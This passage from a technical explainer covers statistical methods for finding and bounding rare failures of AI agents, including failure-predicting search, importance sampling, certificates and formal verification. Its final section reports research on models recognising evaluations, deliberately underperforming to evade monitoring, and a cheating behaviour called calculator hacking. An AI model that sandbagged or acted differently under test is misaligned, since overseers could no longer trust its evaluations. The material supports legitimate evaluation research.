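The developer claims that the mouse succeeds in every 15-by-15 maze with a route to the cheese, so any such maze where it fails is a counterexample, however odd the maze looks. This holds even for mazes that the training generator could not have made, such as those the search produced. Those mazes would not be counterexamples to a claim about only the generator's mazes.

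The worst results of a search may be bad luck, as with the worst of many cells, so the evaluator has to rerun the agent on each suspicious task. Suppose the mouse fails 10 of 100 new rollouts in a maze the search found. A mouse with a success rate of at least 0.95 in that maze would have less than a 3% chance of failing 10 or more, so this is good evidence against the developer's claim.

Local search is weak when failures are very rare. If the agent succeeds in every rollout on every maze tried so far, all the mazes look equally safe, and the search has no basis for choosing which walls to change. It is little better than random sampling until it happens to hit a failure.

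### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Uesato and colleagues wanted a network that predicts f(x) = 1 − p(x), the probability that the agent fails on task x, without running the agent. Training it on the finished agent would require many failures, and the humanoid would need more than a million rollouts to produce ten. They therefore used information from agents that fail more often.

Earlier versions of the agent fail much more often, and the developer already has their results from training. Each record contains the task, whether the agent failed, how far training had progressed, and in some cases how much random noise the training process was adding to the agent's actions. The researchers discarded the rollouts from the beginning of training, when failures were very frequent, and trained the predictor on the last 150,000 rollouts of a driving agent and the last 200,000 of the humanoid.

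The method assumes that earlier versions fail in ways related to the finished agent's failures. In the simplest case, the failure probability of version v on task x is

f(x, v) = g(x) h(v),

where g(x) is the difficulty of the task and h(v) is the weakness of the version. A version that fails 100 times as often as the finished agent provides 100 times as many failures from which to learn g. The finished agent's own h is hard to learn because it rarely fails. But h multiplies every task's failure probability by the same number, so the predictor can rank the tasks correctly without it.

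The search then works as follows:

1. Draw a pool of random tasks from the test distribution, 1,000 for driving or 10,000 for the humanoid.
2. Use the predictor to rate every task in the pool, without running the agent.
3. Run the agent once on the task with the highest predicted failure probability.
4. If the agent succeeds, go back to step 1 with a new pool.

If the predictor were perfect, the fastest search would run the agent repeatedly on the single worst task, as the task-picking adversary does. Drawing a new pool each time guards against a predictor that is wrong about its top-ranked task.

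In the driving tests, a task was a track described by 12 numbers, and a failure was any collision with a wall. For the humanoid, a task was a starting pose, and a failure was a fall. Uesato and colleagues tested five agents of each kind. The table gives the expected number of rollouts before the first failure, as the median over the five agents with the range in brackets:

| Method | Driving | Humanoid |
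|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Replaying tasks failed in training | no use | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) |
| Search with the predictor | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |

For the humanoid, the expected time to find a failure fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. The size of the pool mattered much less than having a predictor. With pools a tenth as large, the median number of rollouts needed to find a failure rose to 23 for driving and 173 for the humanoid, and with pools ten times as large, it fell to 3 and 11.

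Replaying old failures is simple but unreliable. In one of the five humanoid tests it found no failures, and the researchers had to go back to random testing. An agent can learn to handle the exact tasks it once failed and still fail on others like them.

Later methods use the predictor to alter tasks as well as to rank them. Biagiola and Tonella calculate which changes to a task would most increase its predicted probability of failure, then make those changes. On a parking agent, a walking humanoid and a self-driving car, this method found 50% more failures overall than the 2018 ranking method.

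The predictor has also improved. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that simulates the whole rollout step by step, including the agent's actions, and then estimates whether it ends in failure. In 50 tests of a parking agent, the best version of DreamTest found an average of 14.5 failures that weren't in the training log. The best combination with an older kind of predictor found 11.2, and random testing found 0.5. On a simulated car, the best version with the new predictor found 12.2 failures and the best with the older kind found 6.8. On a humanoid, they found 21.5 and 17.6, a difference that could be due to chance. For both the car and the humanoid, the best results came from simply ranking random tasks, as in 2018. These agents failed on between 1.4% and 12.8% of ordinary tasks, so their failures were far more common than those of the 2018 humanoid.

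### Importance sampling

A search makes an agent look much worse than it is. The humanoid failed about once in 33 searched tasks but only once in 110,000 ordinary ones. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each result a weight. The evaluator draws tasks from a proposal distribution Q, which favours dangerous tasks, instead of the test distribution D. The estimated failure rate from n rollouts is

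ê = (1/n) Σ W(xᵢ)Cᵢ, with W(x) = D(x)/Q(x),

where Cᵢ is 1 if rollout i failed and 0 if it succeeded. A task that Q draws ten times as often as D therefore counts for a tenth as much. The expected value of each weighted result is

Σ Q(x) · D(x)/Q(x) · f(x) = Σ D(x) f(x) = e,

so the estimate is right on average for any Q, provided that Q gives some probability to every task that can occur and on which the agent can fail.

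Suppose a cell contains 1,000 equally likely tasks and the agent always fails on two of them, so e is 0.2%. A predictor flags 20 tasks as dangerous, including those two. Before each rollout, the evaluator tosses a coin and draws one task, from the 20 flagged tasks on heads or from all 1,000 on tails.

| | Each flagged task | Each other task |
|---|---|---|
| Number of such tasks | 20 | 980 |
| Probability under D | 0.001 | 0.001 |
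| Probability under Q | 0.0255 | 0.0005 |
| Weight, D/Q | 0.039 | 2 |

In 250 rollouts, the evaluator can expect about 13 failures, and the chance of seeing none is about two in a million. The raw failure rate would be 5.2%, but each failure counts for only 0.039 of a failure, so the weighted estimate is 0.20%, with a standard error of about 0.055 percentage points. With 250 random rollouts, the standard error would be 0.28 points, which is larger than the failure rate itself. Random testing would need about 6,700 rollouts to match the weighted estimate's precision.

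Now suppose the predictor flags only one of the two failing tasks. About 88% of evaluations will never draw the other one, and their estimates will average about 0.1%, half the true rate. The remaining 12% will draw it with a weight of 2, which adds at least 0.8 percentage points to the estimate. The average over many evaluations is still exactly 0.2%, but an evaluator who runs only one will usually get a number that is too low. Drawing only flagged tasks would always give about 0.1%, with nothing to suggest an error.

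### Why the best proposal contains a square root

The variance of one weighted result is

Σ D(x)² f(x)/Q(x) − e².

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum can't be smaller than (Σ D(x)√f(x))². It reaches this minimum when Q(x) is proportional to D(x)√f(x), which Uesato and colleagues prove is the best proposal.

Because of the square root, a task that the agent always fails should be sampled ten times as often as an equally common task that it fails 1% of the time, rather than a hundred times as often. At a hundred times, the occasional failures on the second task would have such large weights that a single one could swing the estimate. If every f(x) is 0 or 1, the square root makes no difference. The best proposal then draws only failing tasks and gives an estimate with zero variance, but using it would require already knowing all the failing tasks. When failure probabilities are small,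 √f(x) is almost the same as √(p(x)(1 − p(x))), the quantity that Neyman allocation uses to divide rollouts between cells.

The researchers sample from this proposal by drawing a random task from D and keeping it with probability √f(x), using the predictor's estimate of f. If they reject the task, they draw another without running the agent. To calculate the weights, they also need the average of √f over the test distribution, which they estimate by applying the predictor to many random tasks.

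Estimating the true failure rate to within a factor of three, 95% of the time, took 750 rollouts in the driving task, compared with 11,000 under random testing, and 15,000 in the humanoid task, compared with 510,000. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than those for finding a first failure, because an estimate has to include every kind of failure that contributes much to the total.

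Such estimates can also help a developer choose which version of an agent to release. The researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid saved at different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, even after 500,000 rollouts, so it couldn't rank those 36. The version chosen using the weighted estimates failed less than a third as often as the one random testing would have picked. The last version wasn't the most reliable, because the failure rate didn't fall steadily during training.

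### Failures concentrated on a few values

Importance sampling saves the most trials when a few task features account for most failures. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) on language models that answer nearly every question correctly. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. They used nine templates for school mathematics problems, each with about 100,000 versions that differ in names and numbers. For each question, they took a majority vote over several answers from the same model and counted a failure if the vote was wrong.

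The failures were concentrated in problems with particular values. In one template, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures occurred when the water part of a sugar-to-water ratio was 1. The model tended to convert unnecessarily between cups and teaspoons. In another template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when a fraction was 2/7. In a third, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures occurred when an area was 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

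To find such values automatically, the researchers used the cross-entropy method. The proposal starts uniform, with a separate probability for each value of each feature. In each of ten rounds, the method draws questions from the current proposal, keeps those the model fails, and weights them by D/Q. It then moves the proposal a tenth of the way towards the frequency of each value among the weighted failures. If a round produces no failures, the proposal doesn't change. Finally, the method mixes in some of the original distribution, as with the coin in the example, and uses the result for importance sampling.

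Importance sampling needed up to 156 times fewer inferences than uniform sampling to reach a given precision. The largest reduction was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single template, with votes over 16 answers. With votes over four answers, the reduction on the same template was only 1.06 times. No other combination of model and template had a reduction of more than about 17 times, and in a few cases importance sampling was slightly worse. Larger votes help because they remove chance errors and leave the questions that the model consistently gets wrong.

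The estimates also distinguish between models whose ordinary accuracy figures look the same. On one template, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate, but their failure rates were 0.025%, 0.033% and 0.061%.

The researchers left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to analyse, and the rates they report are still well above one in 100,000. At that rate, a round of 10,000 questions would have about a 90% chance of producing no failures, so the cross-entropy method would have almost nothing to learn from. This is why Uesato and colleagues rejected the method for their humanoid. An evaluator with access to weaker versions of the system can start from those versions' failures instead.

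Kim and colleagues also aim for a proposal proportional to D(x)f(x), without the square root. This is the best choice only if the model either always or never fails each question, which is roughly true with large votes.

### A bound for weighted results

Weighted results aren't simple counts of successes and failures, so the exact bound for a success rate doesn't apply to them. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound that does. The method takes a set of starting states that are safe according to a simplified model of a machine, and uses a more realistic simulation to estimate how many of them are unsafe. In one example, a car has to brake without hitting the car ahead. The simplified model assumed that the car could slow by 8 metres per second every second, but the simulation allowed only 3. The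 unsafe states lay in a small region near the edge of the supposedly safe set, where random testing rarely samples.

Their method uses a Gaussian process to locate the dangerous region. It then draws a fraction α of the tasks from that region and the rest from the original distribution. This keeps every weight at or below 1/(1 − α), just as the coin toss, with α equal to one half, kept the weights at or below 2. If V is the sample variance of the weighted results, then with confidence 1 − β the failure rate is at most

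ê + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7 ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1)(1 − α)).

A good proposal makes V small, so the last term dominates, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With random testing, the gap between the bound and the true rate shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. In the braking example, the measured convergence rates were close to these predictions.

The gain was much smaller for a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, because the method's estimate of the dangerous region missed some failures. After a million rollouts, the method's upper bound on the failure rate was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for random testing and a true rate of about 1.37%. The failure-rate estimate was still valid because the method drew most tasks from the original distribution.

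With few rollouts, the bound is very loose. In the coin example, 250 rollouts and 95% confidence give an upper limit of about 7%, although the estimate is 0.2%. The formula is part of the reason, but a better one couldn't help very much, because only about 122 of the 250 rollouts would use unflagged tasks. Even if the agent succeeded in all 122, it could plausibly fail on up to 2.4% of those tasks. An evaluator who doesn't want to rely on the predictor still needs about 3/e rollouts without a failure on the tasks the predictor rates as safe.

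### When a search finds nothing

A search based on earlier versions can miss failures that only the finished agent has. Xu and colleagues measured how common these are by rerunning tasks from the training logs with the finished agents. For the simulated car, 227 of 5,162 tasks had changed from failure to success, and 291 had changed from success to failure, making up about 44% of the finished agent's failures. Some of the changes may be due to chance, but the log is still an imperfect guide to where the finished agent fails.

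A predictor can also assign a very low failure probability to a region where the agent does fail, as it did with the unflagged task in the example. Uesato and colleagues expect their predictor to mostly overestimate failure probabilities, because it learned from weaker agents. For the humanoid, they also designed it to give higher failure probabilities to poses unlike any in its training data. The evaluator can also run random tests alongside the search and use the estimate from the random tests if they produce at least several failures. In the worst case, this requires twice as many tests as random testing alone.

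If the agent fails only when a rare, specific trigger is present, it succeeds even on tasks that nearly contain the trigger, so results on those tasks can't guide a predictor or a local search toward the failure.

A search that finds no failures is therefore weaker evidence of safety when the search itself is weak. Kohli and colleagues note that many models look robust against weak attacks but have essentially zero accuracy against stronger ones. Similarly, the Go attackers that got stuck in training made their targets look safer than they were.

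Let s be the strength of a search, meaning the probability that it would find a failure of a given kind if the agent had one. A search that finds nothing multiplies the odds that such a failure exists by 1 − s. Suppose the evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent always fails on 0.2% of a cell. The 250 random rollouts have a strength of 39%, so if they find nothing, that probability falls only to 38%. If a search with a strength of 95% found nothing, the probability would fall from 50% to about 5%.

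### Measuring a search by planting failures

An evaluator can measure s by running the search on an agent with known failures. AISI recommends a similar approach in alignment research, where researchers deliberately build misaligned models, called model organisms, and test whether their methods can remove the bad behaviour. AISI wants these models to be as diverse as possible.

The simplest way to plant a failure is to add a rule that overrides the agent on chosen tasks. For example, the evaluator could make the mouse stand still whenever the cheese is in a certain block of squares. This gives exact control over the location and size of the failure. Another way is to retrain a copy of the agent without some kinds of task, which takes longer but is likely to produce more natural failures. In either case, someone who doesn't know what the evaluator planted should run the search, with the same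 budget and settings as the real evaluation.

Suppose the evaluator makes 60 altered copies of the mouse, with one planted failure in each, and the search gives these invented results:

| Planted failure | Copies in which the search found it | Lowest plausible strength | Remaining probability of such a failure, if 50% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese anywhere in a block of adjoining squares | 20 of 20 | 86% | 12% |
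| Cheese in one quadrant combined with dense walls | 13 of 20 | 44% | 36% |
| One particular wall layout | 1 of 20 | 0.3% | 50% |

The third column gives the exact 95% lower bound for each kind of failure separately, and the last column assumes that the search then finds nothing in the real mouse. Finding nothing would be fairly good evidence that the mouse has no failing block of squares, but almost no evidence about whether it fails on single layouts, even though one failing layout would make the developer's claim false. Pooling the three rows would give an overall strength of 57%, but that figure depends mostly on how many failures of each kind the evaluator chose to plant.

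The evaluator also has to decide whether the planted failures should appear in the training log. A rule added only to the finished agent doesn't affect the log, so it tests whether the search can find new failures. To test how well the search uses old failures, the evaluator must also apply the rule to earlier versions of the agent and retrain the predictor on the altered results. A predictor-guided search will probably do much better on the second test, so reporting only that result would overstate how well it finds new failures.

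## What tested tasks can say about untested ones

Even a long evaluation leaves almost all of the mouse's mazes untested, and we can infer something about those mazes from test results only under some assumption. If the tested tasks are random draws from a distribution, the results limit the share of bad tasks in that distribution. If similar tasks have similar success rates, the results in a cell limit how low the success rate can be on any task in that cell. And if the evaluator has an accurate model of the environment, a computer can sometimes prove a bound that holds for every task.

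### Drawing tasks at random

Suppose the evaluator knew the success rate p(x) exactly for 250 tasks drawn from D, and every rate was at least B. If a share ε of all tasks had success rates below B, the 250 draws would miss all of them with probability (1 − ε)²⁵⁰. This is 1% when ε is 1.8%, so the evaluator could claim with 99% confidence that at least 98.2% of tasks reach B. The tasks don't have to resemble one another for this to work.

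In practice, the evaluator has to estimate each p(x) from a limited number of rollouts. Schnitzer and colleagues prove a certificate for S(B), the share of tasks at or above B, that allows for both sources of error. The evaluator draws n tasks independently and calculates a lower bound on each success rate, such as the exact Clopper–Pearson bound, with a probability of at most β that the bound is wrong. Let k be the number of tasks whose lower bound is below B. For a level B chosen in advance, the certificate is

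S(B) ≥ 1 − ε, with confidence of at least 1 − δ,

where ε is the solution of

Pr[Bin(n − k, 1 − β) ≥ K] − (1 − δ/(n + 1)) = Pr[Bin(n, ε) ≤ n − K].

Bin(n, q) is the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability q. The first term is the probability that at least K of the n − k bounds that reach B are correct. Subtracting the required confidence from it leaves the error allowed for the draw of tasks. The right-hand side is the probability of drawing at most n − K bad tasks when a share ε of all tasks are bad. The evaluator may try every K from 0 to n − k and keep the best result, because the theorem divides δ by n + 1 to account for this choice.

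Suppose an agent succeeds in all 1,000 rollouts on each of 250 tasks, and the evaluator sets B = 0.98, β = 10⁻⁷ and δ = 0.01. Each task's lower bound is the thousandth root of 10⁻⁷, or 0.984, which is above B, so k is zero. With K = 250, the left-hand side is 0.999975 − 0.999960, or about 0.0000148. The right-hand side is (1 − ε)²⁵⁰, so ε is 0.0435. The evaluator can be 99% confident that about 95.6% of new tasks have a success rate of at least 0.98.

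At these settings, a few failures are enough to weaken the certificate. A task's lower bound stays above 0.98 with one failure in 1,000 rollouts, but not with two. If five of the 250 tasks missed that threshold, the certified share would drop to about 91.5%.

Schnitzer and colleagues tested the certificate in four simulated environments: a grid with two slippery bridges, two running robots whose mass and size varied between tasks, and a robot that had to visit some coloured zones in order while avoiding others. They used 50 to 200 tasks with 100 to 1,000 rollouts each, and compared the certified shares with estimates from ten million rollouts per environment. The certified share never exceeded the estimated true share and was usually close to it. The calculation typically took about a hundredth of a second, and always less than a fifth of a second.

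The number of tasks limited what these tests could certify. At the researchers' settings (β = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01), the certified share couldn't exceed about 80% with 50 tasks or 93% with 200, even for a perfect agent.

### Why more rollouts can't replace more tasks

If the evaluator spends the same 250,000 rollouts on only 25 tasks, the theorem certifies just 73%. The evaluator learns each tested task's success rate very precisely, but a sample of 25 can miss a kind of task that makes up a tenth of the class.

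A shorter argument shows the trade-off when the agent never fails. A task with a success rate below 0.98 gets through m rollouts without a failure with a probability of less than 0.98ᵐ. If a share ε of tasks are below 0.98, the chance of seeing no failures on n tasks is therefore at most (1 − ε(1 − 0.98ᵐ))ⁿ. Setting this equal to 1% gives the following results for 250,000 rollouts:

| Tasks | Rollouts on each | Share of tasks certified at 0.98 or above |
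|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10,000 | 83.2% |
| 250 | 1,000 | 98.2% |
| 2,500 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 25,000 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 250,000 | 1 | 99.9% |

The first two figures are higher than the theorem's because the evaluator decides beforehand to issue a certificate only if there are no failures, so the bound doesn't have to allow for a choice of K. With 25 tasks, even unlimited rollouts would certify only 83.2%.

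Repeated rollouts of each task are useful when the agent sometimes fails. If its success rate is 0.95 on every task, an evaluator who runs each task once can learn only that the average is about 0.95, which is consistent with up to half of the tasks being below 0.9. With 1,000 rollouts on each of 250 tasks, the evaluator could usually certify that more than 90% of tasks have a success rate of at least 0.9.

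Like any share of tasks, the certified share doesn't limit how badly the mouse can do on the rest, so a certificate of this kind can't support the claim that the mouse succeeds in every maze.

The certificate also applies only to new tasks from the same distribution. If the distribution changes by a limited amount, a weaker bound still holds, as it did for CVaR. In the worked case, if no task becomes more than five times as common, the share of tasks below 0.98 is at most five times 4.35%, or about 22%. The certificate does not cover tasks that occur in real use but that D never draws. Schnitzer and colleagues leave the move from simulation to reality for future work.

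### Assuming that success changes gradually

Sampling can support a claim about every task if the success rate can't change too quickly between similar tasks. Suppose the evaluator can measure the distance between tasks, and that p(x) changes by at most L per unit of distance. Let d be the diameter of a cell, the greatest distance between any two tasks in it. For any task x in the cell, every other task there has a success rate of at most p(x) + Ld. The cell success rate p_k is an average of such rates, so it can't exceed p(x) + Ld either. Therefore

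p(x) ≥ p_k − Ld, for every x in cell k.

Suppose the reward can be anywhere in a room ten metres square, and moving it by one metre changes the success rate by at most 0.02. A cell one metre square has a diameter of 1.41 metres, so Ld is 0.028. To show that the success rate is at least 0.95 everywhere, the evaluator must show that each of the 100 cell rates is at least 0.978. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 137 rollouts in each cell with no failures, or 13,700 altogether. Cells two metres square would be too large, because Ld would be 0.057 and even a cell rate of 1 would guarantee only 0.943.

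The number of rollouts needed rises steeply with the number of features. If the agent's starting position also varies and L stays the same, a task has four coordinates instead of two. Dividing each coordinate into one-metre steps gives 10,000 cells, each two metres in diameter. Each cell needs 299 rollouts without a failure, or about three million in total.

Evaluators rarely know L, because most agents have no formula for their success rate. Schnitzer and colleagues' five-step example does have one. If s is the chance of a slip at each step, the success rate is (1 − s)⁵, so L = 5 is large enough. Without a formula, evaluators can measure how quickly the success rate changes between tested tasks, but the steepest change they find is only a lower bound on L, because the rate may change faster between tasks they didn't test.

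Some failures are so abrupt that no useful L exists. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) show a simulated robot that turns right and left in an endless loop and never reaches its target. When they added an obstacle 30 degrees to the robot's left, it escaped the loop and reached the target. If neither the agent nor the environment involves chance, every p(x) is 0 or 1, so the success rate jumps wherever it changes.

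The evaluator can sometimes use a margin measured on a continuous scale instead of the success rate. Suppose a drone flies without randomness and stays at least 0.5 metres from every wall on a tested track, and this margin shrinks by at most two metres for each metre that a gate moves. Then the drone can't hit a wall if the gate moves by less than 25 centimetres. But margins can also jump when a small change in the task leads the agent to choose a different action.

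### Proving a bound for every task

Formal verification replaces the assumption about gradual change with calculations on the agent's network and a model of the environment. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, bound the probability that a controller fails within a fixed number of time steps, for every starting state in a region. Their method works roughly as follows:

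1. Take a box of starting states, such as all pendulum angles and speeds within certain ranges.
2. Calculate limits on the network's outputs over the whole box. If these show that the network chooses the same action everywhere in it, keep the box. Otherwise, cut it in half and check each half.
3. Use the model to calculate a new box that contains every state the action could lead to. Where chance affects the outcome, calculate one box for each possibility.
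4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the required number of time steps. Count a box as a failure if any part of it lies in the failure region.
5. Calculate the highest possible failure probability for each starting box. If it is too high, split that starting box and repeat the calculation.

The result covers infinitely many starting states, including the worst. It can be too pessimistic, because a box usually includes states that the agent would never reach. A high bound may therefore mean either that the agent fails or only that the boxes are too large, so the method splits them.

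Bacci and Parker tested controllers that balanced a pendulum or a pole on a cart, with a 20% chance at each step that the action would happen twice. The networks had three layers of 64 units. For the pendulum, they proved that some regions of starting states had no chance of failure within seven time steps, and they found more such regions by splitting boxes. But seven steps is short compared with training rollouts, which could last 1,000, and the calculation already involved about 225,000 boxes. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) extended the approach to agents that choose their actions at random.

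Amir and colleagues made the problem easier by checking for specific mistakes instead of verifying whole rollouts. They trained 780 navigation agents with success rates of at least 96% in training. Each agent's network had only two hidden layers of 16 units. For each agent, a verification program looked for sensor readings that would cause any of six kinds of mistake, in which the robot either drives into an obstacle when it could have turned away or turns on the spot forever. The program found at least one kind of mistake in 778 of the agents.

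These agents could still succeed often, because the readings that trigger a mistake may be rare. But a single such reading disproves a claim about every task if it can occur in the class. A common search method that follows the network's gradients towards a failure found only 1,421 of the 2,126 collision problems that the verifier found. After 12 hours, 9.6% of the verifier's own checks were still unfinished, all of them checks for full circles of 12 turns. Even the two agents that passed might not always reach the target, since the checks covered only these six mistakes.

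Any such proof depends on the model. If a real motor is weaker than the model's motor, the proof may not hold for the real robot.

### Certificate functions

The progress function that Subramanian and colleagues learn from example solutions covers a whole family of tasks. In one family, a car has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, and its starting point moves by a fixed distance from each task to the next. The function C(s, i) gives a number for state s in task i, and it has to meet four conditions:

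- It is never negative at safe states on the example routes.
- It falls by at least some fixed amount at every step of an example until the car reaches the goal.
- It is lower in each task than in the one before.
- It is negative at every unsafe state.

If C starts at 10 and falls by more than 0.5 at each step without becoming negative, the car must reach the goal within 20 steps, and it can't pass through an unsafe state on the way. This is the idea behind the paper's theorem. The theorem covers only the example routes, so it doesn't show that a new agent will succeed on an untested task.

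The researchers compare agents by running them on unseen tasks and counting the steps that violate a condition. Their experiments used 15 unseen tasks in the car environments and 6 in the robot-arm environments, and agents with fewer violations solved more of them. Part of this correlation is automatic, because every step after a collision counts as a violation.

A violation doesn't prove that the agent will fail, since the agent might take a detour and still reach the goal. An absence of violations doesn't prove that it will succeed on other tasks. The function is a neural network trained to meet the conditions, and the researchers don't verify that it meets them everywhere. The method also assumes a deterministic environment, and its counts don't bound p(x).

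### Errors in the simulator

Most of these results come from simulators, where p(x) may differ from the real-world success rate. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) addresses how to combine a few real rollouts with many simulated ones to get a valid confidence interval for a robot's average real-world performance.

One way to estimate an agent's real success rate is to run many tasks in simulation, run a smaller set in both simulation and reality, and correct for the difference. Suppose a robot succeeds in 92% of a very large number of simulated tasks. On 50 other tasks, it succeeds 45 times in simulation but only 40 times in reality, and every real success is also a simulated one. The success rate on these 50 tasks is 10 percentage points higher in simulation, so the corrected estimate is 82%. Its standard error is about 4.2 points, compared with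 5.7 for the 50 real rollouts alone. If simulated and real results differed more often, the simulated rollouts would help less. The correction applies to the average, so it could still miss a particular kind of task on which the robot succeeds only in simulation.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI directly measured the gap between a language model's behaviour in testing and in real use. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a user's message and had a new model write the next response. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in these responses, then compared those rates with the rates in real use after the new model's release.

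Across three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model for 11 of the 20 behaviours. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts were more accurate for 8. The worst forecast was for a form of cheating that the team calls calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

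To find the cause of such errors, the team also used conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment. These had the right mixture of requests, so any remaining error came from the simulated environment, where, for example, tools behaved differently from the real ones. The simulated environment was the main source of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Realistic tasks are therefore not enough if the environment responds unrealistically.

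### Agents that can tell a test from real use

Whether a task is a test or real use can itself be a task feature. Call this feature t, and write the success rate as p(x, t). If every rollout is a test, the evaluator has no data on real use, however many values of x they try. This matters even if the agent has no concept of testing. A robot that relies on the simulator's perfectly even lighting, for example, has the same problem as the agent that relied on grass and sand.

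Language models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from evaluations or real use. They scored each model by the probability that it rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real-use transcript, so guessing would give 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than that company's older ones. Some of this apparent ability may come from other cues, since which model had written a real-use transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variance in how test-like it seemed.

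*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of six open-weight models, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale.

The evidence is mixed on whether models that can recognise a test behave differently in one. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models had a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests, and another that found little effect when models mentioned being tested. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which changing the internal signals associated with test awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour. Any resulting error can go in either direction, since a model might behave better because it expects scrutiny, deliberately underperform, or misbehave because it thinks nothing in the test is real.

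Developers now commonly track how often a model mentions being tested. Anthropic reported in its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model did so significantly more than earlier ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the language model Beam did so at similar rates in safety tests and in real use, except in a test of attempts to bypass its safeguards. The report also notes that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it, so a low rate doesn't show that the model is unaware.

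OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. Because the test was adversarial, it doesn't show that the model does this in ordinary evaluations. In an update to the card, OpenAI added that seeing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

Making tests more realistic reduces the difference between testing and real use. Williams and colleagues found that models identified replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as they did real ones, and far less often than traditional evaluations. After release, the evaluator can also check a random sample of real tasks. If 3,000 such tasks produce no failures, the average failure rate in real use is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. This evidence needs no simulator, but it covers only the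 mixture of tasks during the sampling period and arrives after people have started to rely on the agent.
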